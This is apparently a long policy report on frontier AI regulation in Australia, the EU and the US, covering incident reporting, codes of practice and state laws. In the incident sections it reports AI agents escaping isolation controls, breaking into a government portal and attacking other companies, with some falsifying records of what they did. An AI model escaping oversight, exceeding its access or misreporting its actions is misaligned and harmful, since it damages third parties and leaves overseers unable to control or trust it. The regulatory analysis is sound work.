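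PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* was still fairly critical of the government. It found that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks and were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider the wider policy questions early. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, gave a more positive account on 10 November, saying the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". Nobody outside government could compare the two at the time because ministers had not yet published the report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

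The government accepted all 18 recommendations. Several of the most important ones only ask it to consider or explore something, so accepting them does not commit it to a particular law. The main ones for frontier developers are:

- **Closer contact with developers (1 and 2).** The government should exchange staff and technical information with frontier companies, and encourage them to do research, training and safety work in Australia so that it has more leverage over them.
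- **Mandatory reporting (3).** It should consider a duty to report AI safety incidents within a set time, including misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a model's developer did not intend.
- **Protection for those who report (4).** It should explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers that disclose them.
- **Criminal law (8).** It should consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and an offence of failing to prevent harm by a model.

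Sending officials to work inside AI companies would improve the government's knowledge, but it also risks the regulatory capture that critics of principles-based regulation describe. A large data centre near Sydney can also give the company and the government leverage over each other, since the company has something to lose if it defies the regulator and the government could lose jobs and investment if it regulates strictly.

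Australia's main hacking offences generally require proof that a person meant to gain access and knew they had no permission. That is hard to prove when employees gave an agent an ordinary research task and it broke in by itself. Under the offence proposed in the recommendation on criminal law, prosecutors would have to show that a company developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and that the company, in the wording of Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent this. They would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials.

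This offence conflicts somewhat with the protection for disclosures, because a company will be slower to report an incident if prosecutors can use its report as evidence. The reviewers suggested modelling the protection on Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how agencies may use information that companies give them about cyberattacks. The two proposals could work together if the law protected the report and left investigators to find other evidence. But in a case like the Medicare one, nearly all the evidence of what the agent did and how its developer had tried to restrain it would be in the developer's own files.

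A parliamentary committee on AI, with members from both main parties, had sent Albanese its own advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts placed in leading AI companies to report on safety, an idea that Andy Burnham also raised in Britain. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That condition would not bind a company that trains its models elsewhere.

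### Six duties and a regulator

The law Albanese outlined on 10 November would apply to frontier AI companies operating in Australia. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists its six duties. Most are broad as announced, and a bill would have to answer the questions in the last column before a company could know what to do.

| Planned duty | Principle or rule, as announced | What a bill would have to settle |
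|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Principle | Which controls are adequate, and how to check them in a laboratory abroad |
| Identify and reduce major risks from models | Principle | Which risks count, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | Principle until the law sets a deadline | What counts as an incident, and when the clock starts |
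| Allow independent evaluation of models | Close to a rule | Whether it happens before release, and what follows a bad result |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Close to a rule | Whether a company may weaken its own framework |
| Respond to new standards and rules as technology changes | Depends on the later rules | Who may write them, and whether Parliament must approve |

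The duty to respond to new rules suggests something like a framework statute, which would make the requirements easier to update. But members of Parliament might have to vote on the bill before they knew what the requirements would be.

The first duty would cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the agent in the Medicare portal. A law that applied only after a company released a model would not have covered that agent.

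The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach their safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Ritchie and colleagues recommended a similar separation between institute and regulator for Britain. In Australia, a developer that refused the institute access would break the law, so the institute would depend less on developers' goodwill.

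### What the government has not decided

Descriptions of the timetable have varied. In July Albanese and his colleagues expected the standards to become law early in 2027, while Information Age reported that the bill would reach Parliament at about that time. The National Cabinet, in which the prime minister meets state and territory leaders, referred to developing national laws by early 2027. By November the government planned to introduce the bill in 2027 but had not set a date or said when the duties would start.

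The definition of a frontier company is also loose. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) describes these companies as developers of "the most technologically advanced models". The government has not announced a computing threshold like those in California and the EU. It is unclear which companies would count as "operating in Australia". OpenAI almost certainly would, because it sells ChatGPT there. A foreign developer with no Australian customers might not, even if it lost control of an agent that attacked an Australian website.

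Ministers have given no figure for the penalties and have not decided whether to create the criminal offence. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the planned law. That would depend on how the law defines an incident. California's reporting duty is mostly limited to cases that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so it probably would not cover an intrusion like this one. A broad definition would produce many more reports. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and a regulator that also wanted to hear about near misses would need enough staff to read all the reports.

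### Whether the incident caused the change

The June incident can't explain why Australia decided to legislate on AI at all, although White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the new duties as the government's response to it. Albanese announced legislation on 15 July, four weeks before the date by which OpenAI had recorded the breach and eight weeks before the company's email arrived.

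The breach is a much better explanation for what the government added in November. The July press release included no duties for frontier developers and no regulator, and both appeared seven weeks after the breach became public. The duty to notify the government and the requirement for security controls during development fit the incident closely. Under its terms of reference, the rapid review would also inform the AI standards, so ministers had linked the two from the start.

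Other causes probably contributed. OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed intrusions by its own models. Parliament set up its AI committee in August, before the government knew about the Medicare portal incident. California already required published safety frameworks, so Australia might have copied that duty anyway. A draft from before September showing that ministers already planned to regulate frontier models would be the best evidence against the incident's importance, but they have published none.

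The breach probably led the government to widen a law it was already preparing. Information Age made a similar point when it wrote that the incident had given the government "more fuel" to legislate. The bill in preparation may have mattered as much as the breach, because ministers who wanted to respond could add duties to it. The British government had no AI bill under way when it faced reports of similar attacks that autumn, and it chose to seek an international agreement.

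### Objections and the government's replies

Much of the criticism dates from July, when the plan was mainly about data centres and the new office. Angus Taylor, the leader of the opposition, said the Office of AI would create "more bureaucracy" and slow down Australia's use of the technology. Kuang's *Australia is changing course on AI* reports that Albanese had argued that national standards would speed up approvals, and that he did not want to legislate for every possible risk because Australia might then miss out on investment altogether. Taylor's objection has more force against a regulator that can inspect and fine companies than against an office that coordinates policy. But the duties would fall only on frontier developers, so most Australian businesses would have no new paperwork.

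The Greens thought the July plan was too weak. Their senator David Shoebridge complained that the office would have no statutory powers and called it "a single door in his office". The November plan largely addresses this complaint, at least on paper, because Parliament would create the regulator by law and give it power to punish.

Environmental groups objected that the government was welcoming data centres while leaving them without binding rules until at least 2027. Ministers replied that the new law would make operators pay for their own power and water infrastructure. The parties are less divided over copyright than Britain's were. Jonno Duniam, the opposition senator who co-chairs the parliamentary committee, wants creators to control their work and be paid for it, and the government has ruled out an exception that would let companies train on it freely. Most of the disagreement is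 with the AI industry. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks the regulator will be effective only if companies train models in Australia, and sees the copyright rules as the main obstacle to that.

Arabia's argument is strong for duties that require inspecting a laboratory, but weaker for incident reports and published frameworks, which a company can send from anywhere. The developers have not threatened to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and OpenAI offered to work with the government on the bill. Their support may weaken once the bill contains deadlines and penalties.

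Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on searching its records for incidents, so a fixed fine of US$10 million would have equalled less than 20 days of that spending. A penalty set as a share of worldwide turnover, as in the EU, would be much harder to ignore.

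Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, responded to calls for tougher criminal law by saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence of failing to prevent harm would put that idea into law, but it would punish the company, whereas Walsh wants its leaders to be liable. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare portal.

The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people able to test frontier models and investigate serious incidents, and how anyone would know they were competent. The recommended staff exchanges with AI companies might train some of these people, but many of them would then be checking companies they had worked for.

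## The European Union: a statute filled in by a code of practice

Most of what Australia plans to require of frontier developers has been law in the European Union since August 2025. Under the AI Act, companies that offer the most capable models in Europe must test them, reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in a few broad sentences, and a voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail.

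The European Commission designed the Act in 2021 for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. Legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and they added a chapter on the general-purpose models behind such products. In the Act's terms, a model is essentially a set of trained weights, and a system is something people can use, such as a chatbot built on that model. The duties for the two are very different. The distinction has caused particular trouble over incident reporting, and the Institute for Law & AI calls it somewhat artificial in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

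National authorities supervise most AI systems, but only the Commission's AI Office can enforce the duties of model providers (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

### Which models the Act covers

The model rules apply to any "provider" that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not it charges for it. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers wherever they are based. A developer also puts its model on the market when it builds the model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in Europe, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

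Under the European Commission's test, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can produce one of the outputs listed in the Commission's *General FAQ*: text, speech, or images or video made from text. The Act still doesn't apply to such a model while its developer uses it only for research, development or prototyping before release, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*.

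The Act is less clear about finished models that a company uses only internally. The Commission's 2024 guidance exempts some models that a company builds into systems for its own internal processes, but not models with systemic risk. This suggests the drafters did not want the most powerful models to escape the Act through internal use. But the provision concerns systems put into service in the EU, and most leading developers do their internal work in the United States.

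The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Nobody could apply that definition quickly to a new model, so the Act starts with a number:

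1. The developer estimates how many operations it will use in training. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk.
2. The developer notifies the Commission once it knows that it is building such a model.
3. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, under a procedure that Taylor Wessing describes.
4. The Commission publishes a list of the models it has classed as posing systemic risk.

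By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore use about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same data would use about 1.8 × 10²⁵ and exceed it.

The threshold is convenient because a company can do this calculation before training starts. But the result is only a rough guide to danger, since a developer with better methods can produce a more capable model with less computation. The Commission can address this by designating models below the threshold, a power that CSIS contrasts with the fixed thresholds in American state laws.

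### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request
- give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
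- publish a summary of the training content

These duties are fairly close to rules. Two annexes list the minimum contents of the documents, and the AI Office provides a template for the public summary. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. These duties are mostly stated as principles, and the code of practice supplies some of the missing detail.

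| Duty in Article 55 | What the wording leaves open | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards | Which methods reflect "the state of the art" | Results for a "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose testers have tried to bring out everything it can do |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Which risks, and how much is acceptable | Four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation |
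| Report serious incidents | What is serious, and how long "undue delay" is | Deadlines of two to fifteen days |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | What level of cybersecurity is "adequate" | A written goal naming the attackers the company must keep out, including insiders |

Even under the code, each signatory writes its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and must justify them to the AI Office. Britain's business committee objected to companies making that decision for the public. In the EU, a regulator can at least challenge a company's criteria, though it has no official figure to compare them with.

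### Who wrote the code, and what signing it does

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, rightsholders and campaign groups. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the date set in the Act but three weeks before the duties on models began to apply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and a longer chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55.

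Signing the code gives a company a known way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and plans to focus on whether they follow the code. It also promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty, in a text reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The code doesn't bind the courts, but until a court rules, the code and the Commission's guidelines are the most authoritative interpretation of the Act.

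Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

A company that doesn't sign the code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" under *Article 55, EU AI Act*. Meta, for example, could use a different method for testing whether a model helps people build weapons, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that the method was good enough. Officials will probably compare any alternative with the code, since they have no other detailed description of good practice. So the code may influence companies that rejected it, much as Britain's approved codes influence employers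 who choose other safety measures.

A harmonised standard could also replace the code. Once European standards bodies publish one for these duties, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to comply, which the code doesn't offer. That would move the EU a step further from principles towards rules. However, legislators have removed one way to strengthen the code itself. The original Act allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by implementing act, but the new version of Article 56, in the text of the amending law published by the Future of Life Institute, leaves that power out.

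### Why a serious incident may go unreported

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI.

Article 55 requires developers to track and document serious incidents and report "relevant information" about them to the AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

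- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added the chapter on models. It was hard to apply even to systems. DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry had widely criticised its vague and undefined terms.

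On a literal reading of the Act, OpenAI did not have to report even the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, and 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. Some falsified the records of what they had done. But nobody was hurt, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information suggests a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining ground for reporting is harm to property, which in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

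The Commission's guidelines avoid this result by counting "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model" as serious incidents. One of their examples is "(self-)exfiltration", in which someone, or the model itself, copies the model's weights out of a secure environment. The Institute for Law & AI infers from the word "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code is clearer because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement led to it, even indirectly.

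The institute thinks EU courts should accept this broader reading, since they interpret laws partly by their purpose, and the duty exists so that regulators learn about dangers only the company can see. A developer could reply that the Commission can't expand a statutory definition through guidance, especially if the result is a fine. EU law also requires a clear legal basis for penalties, so the developer might win.

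The other obstacle is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI has described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as an internal one "not intended for public release". Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including what the internal model did. If only the internal model had taken part, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not disclosing the incident.

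OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Its record on two earlier incidents is worse.

| Incident in 2026 | What OpenAI's agents did | Main doubt about the duty to report | Reported to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Flooded a public registry of software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials | Whether a cyberattack without physical damage is "serious" | No |
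| Medicare portal, June | Gained unauthorised access to an Australian government system | The same, and whether the Act covers an internal model | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face, July | Escaped a test and attacked another company | The same, though a released model also took part | Yes |

The institute suggests that legal uncertainty may explain part of this pattern. Uncertainty can't explain all of it, because a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI's records don't show that it knew about the Medicare intrusion before August. The intrusion also took place outside Europe, which gave the company another reason to think it had no duty to report it to the AI Office.

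To close the gap, the institute would first have the AI Office amend its guidelines to state that attacks by a model count, as do near misses that reveal a material increase in risk. The guidelines could also cover incidents involving weapons, loss of control or manipulation. The AI Office could make these changes without new legislation, although a court might still disagree with them.

Covering models that never reach the market is harder. The institute would require a report whenever an internal model has a substantial effect in the EU, but concedes that the Act may not support this. It also suggests rewarding companies that report. Aviation regulators protect people from punishment when they report mistakes, and the AI Office could adopt a milder version by treating developers that disclose all their incidents as acting in good faith. Under the code, reporting an incident already does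 not count as admitting wrongdoing. A promise of leniency would help most with incidents that fall just outside the law's scope, because companies otherwise have nothing to lose by staying silent about them.

### The timetable and the reviews

The table shows when each part of the Act applies, including the changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026.

| Date | What happens |
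|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties; rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes apply |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban applies to AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
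| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and policing (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027); the Commission's first major reviews are due |
| 2 August 2029 | The Commission reports on the whole Act, and again every four years |
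| 2 August 2031 | The Commission reports on how well enforcement has worked |

Frontier developers therefore had a year in which their duties were binding but the Commission couldn't punish a breach. During that year, AI Office officials asked companies how they assessed risks and pressed them to improve. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions "technical compliance dialogues".

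The reviews due in August 2028 cover the list of high-risk uses, the transparency rules and the system of supervision. The Commission must also examine whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. Under the European Commission's text of Article 112, no general review of the duties in Articles 53 and 55 is required until the report on the whole Act in August 2029, four years after those duties began to apply. That report must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce the Act, and the Commission must propose amendments where appropriate.

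The Commission can propose an amendment whenever it finds one necessary, and it can change the computing threshold by delegated act. But if officials decided that the Act should cover purely internal models, they would have no deadline before 2029 for saying so.

The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but not the reviews. When the reviews are due in August 2028, the Commission will have eight months' experience of the main high-risk rules instead of the two years originally planned. The rules for AI in regulated products will only start that day. The 2029 report will draw on 20 months' experience of the main rules instead of three years. The Commission will have more experience with frontier models, because its enforcement powers over them began on schedule.

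### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, less than a year before the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, the aim was to align the timetable with technical standards, official guidance and the appointment of national authorities. Companies were supposed to use harmonised standards to show that their systems complied, but the standards were late. In the version of the proposal published by the Council of the EU, the Commission also cited problems that businesses had raised in consultations.

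The proposal would have started the high-risk rules once the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the main group. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan for, but the rules will now start even if the standards are still missing, unless legislators postpone them again.

Critics objected well before the law passed. In November 2025 more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions warned that the Commission's wider package of digital reforms would be a historic retreat on digital rights. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but worried about the delay and asked legislators to keep the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. People who apply for jobs or benefits will wait 16 months longer for the Act's main protections against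 faulty high-risk systems. The delay also favours companies that did little to prepare over those that spent money to meet the original deadline.

The case for delay was still fairly strong, because broad duties without standards would have fallen on thousands of businesses, many of them small. Frontier developers, by contrast, are few and rich, and by August 2025 they had a detailed code to follow. The Omnibus left their duties in place. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while legislators were negotiating that the delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over models.

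In some ways the Omnibus tightened supervision of frontier companies. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying model. For these systems, it can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can also make a company's promises legally binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that won't cooperate. Much of what the AI Office would want to see is in California, which limits the records it can reach with these powers.

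### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over models took effect on 2 August, about two weeks after news of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission can now order a company to reduce a model's risks or restrict its availability. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. Refusing to supply information is enough for a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

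The AI Office has also launched channels for complaints and for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers could help enforce the duty to report incidents by telling officials about any that a company had decided not to report.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies around the world, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests come before any decision to open a formal investigation. The August requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions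 about Article 55, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then.

The Commission's tone hardened in September as more incidents came to light. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that he also raised the possibility of a recall, which the Commission had not previously done publicly over particular incidents.

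In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

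*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The disagreement matters less for a request for information than for a fine. Officials can ask how a company secures and monitors the models it sells in Europe, and the answers may reveal whether the same weaknesses allowed an internal model to escape. To fine the company for the escape itself, the Commission would have to show that the Act applied to that model or that a model the company sells in Europe was involved.

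By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that the questions included how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Under a reporting duty that worked well, it would already have known how many serious incidents there were.

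Outside groups want the AI Office to go further. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, called for full enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Without that capacity, the AI Office can check whether a company's documents are complete but will struggle to tell whether they are true.

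By early December, four months after enforcement began, the Commission had not announced any fines, restrictions or recalls involving frontier models. Four months is a short time to build a case that could survive in court, and the AI Office prefers to start with dialogue. The Commission also has political reasons for caution. When it announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French research group, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape how the rules are enforced for years. The six months end in early February 2027.

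## The United States: state statutes first, federal law undecided

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, although most of the developers that the EU's AI Office is questioning are based there. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The White House has tried to discourage such laws while holding back some models itself, and Congress has not yet decided whether a national law should add to the state laws or replace them.

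### The veto of SB 1047 and the review that followed

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down completely and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. It would also have put duties on the auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, CSIS notes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

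Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law based on evidence about how the technology was developing.

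He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to help supply it. Cuéllar and Hadfield had earlier proposed a national register of frontier models. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar's group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June.

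The report set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that the state should draw on developers' expertise but make them disclose enough for others to check their claims. The most concrete principles concern transparency, whistleblowers, outside evaluation, the reporting of harm, and thresholds that officials can revise. The report did not endorse or oppose any bill.

British ministers had treated poor understanding of the risks as a reason to wait. Bommasani and colleagues agreed that the evidence was immature and that there was no rigorous science of evaluating AI. But they argued that a government can require companies to produce evidence, and that it should consider forecasts, simulations and the history of other industries as well as harms that have already happened. Their argument supports requiring disclosure more strongly than requiring particular safety measures,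 and California's new law is mostly about disclosure.

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced the bill that became that law, SB 53, in January 2025, before the review's final report. At first it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, within weeks of the report, he added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

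### What SB 53 took from the report

| What the report favoured | What SB 53 does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing information about safety practices, testing, training data and effects on society | Requires a safety framework from large developers and a report on each new frontier model | Training data, which another California law covers, and most effects on society |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protects employees whose work includes managing catastrophic risks | Contractors and most other staff, though general employment law gives employees some protection |
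| Evaluation by third parties, with legal protection for the evaluators | Makes developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators | Any duty to use them, and the legal protection |
| A system for reporting harm | Takes reports of critical incidents from developers and the public | Most near misses and smaller harms |
| Thresholds that officials can revise or replace | Requires yearly official advice on the definitions | Any power for officials to make the change themselves |

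The biggest omission is outside evaluation. According to CSIS, a requirement to retain a third-party evaluator was added to the bill in July 2025 and removed before the final vote. SB 53 therefore reflects the "trust" in the report's motto more than the "verify". The state receives documents from developers but has no power under the law to test a model to check whether those documents are accurate.

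The new law also kept the 10²⁶ threshold, so it still doesn't cover the small but dangerous models that Newsom cited in his veto. It changed developers' duties far more, dropping the requirement to be able to shut a model down and the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous one. This suggests that the burden on developers mattered at least as much to the outcome as the objection about size.

### A company's own promises, enforced by the state

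SB 53 sets two tiers of duties. Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. It must publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also write, publish and follow a safety framework.

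In the framework, the company must describe how it decides that a model has become dangerously capable, what it will then do, how it protects the model's weights, and who inside the company is responsible. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally, and the company normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from those models every three months. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

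Incident reports are due at the same office within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm, but the definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the reports without naming the companies.

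Whistleblower protection could help expose a company that quietly breaks its framework. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and keep the people who use it informed about their complaints.

None of these provisions determines how safe a model has to be. Suppose two large developers write about biological weapons in their frameworks. One promises not to release a model that scores above 60% on a named test unless outside experts have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. The other promises "safeguards appropriate to the level of risk". Both then release a model that scores 70% and has weak safeguards. The Attorney General could easily prove that the first company broke its promise, but would struggle to prove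 the same of the second. The company with the stricter promise would face the greater legal risk, so its lawyers would have a reason to recommend vaguer wording next time.

Publication limits this to some extent. A framework has to describe thresholds and mitigations, so an empty one would break the law. Customers, journalists and researchers can compare the frameworks, and a company that weakens its own has to give its reasons, though it doesn't have to do anything more. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* states that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years, with no outside standard to prevent it.

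John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the state laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He argues that requiring transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. His argument is compatible with ARI's if legislators later use what they learn from transparency to set standards.

SB 53 holds companies almost entirely to their own principles on how safe they must be, but on information it imposes state rules that a company can't loosen by editing a document. The penalty is small in either case, since the maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just counts as large and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion.

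The Department of Technology could use its first yearly recommendation on SB 53's definitions, due by 1 January 2027, to propose replacing the computing threshold with a better measure.

### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California completed its own law, SB 53. That version would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and aligned most of the text with SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

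Large developers' main duties in New York will be similar to those in California. They will have to write, publish and follow a framework, and disclose how they assessed each new model. But they will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, where large developers will have to keep filings on their ownership and business structure. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that New York's law also includes a power to make rules. This allows officials to make the law more precise without a new vote in the legislature, which California's law does not. For example, if half of the first incident reports leave out what the model was doing at the time, New York's officials could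 require that information by regulation.

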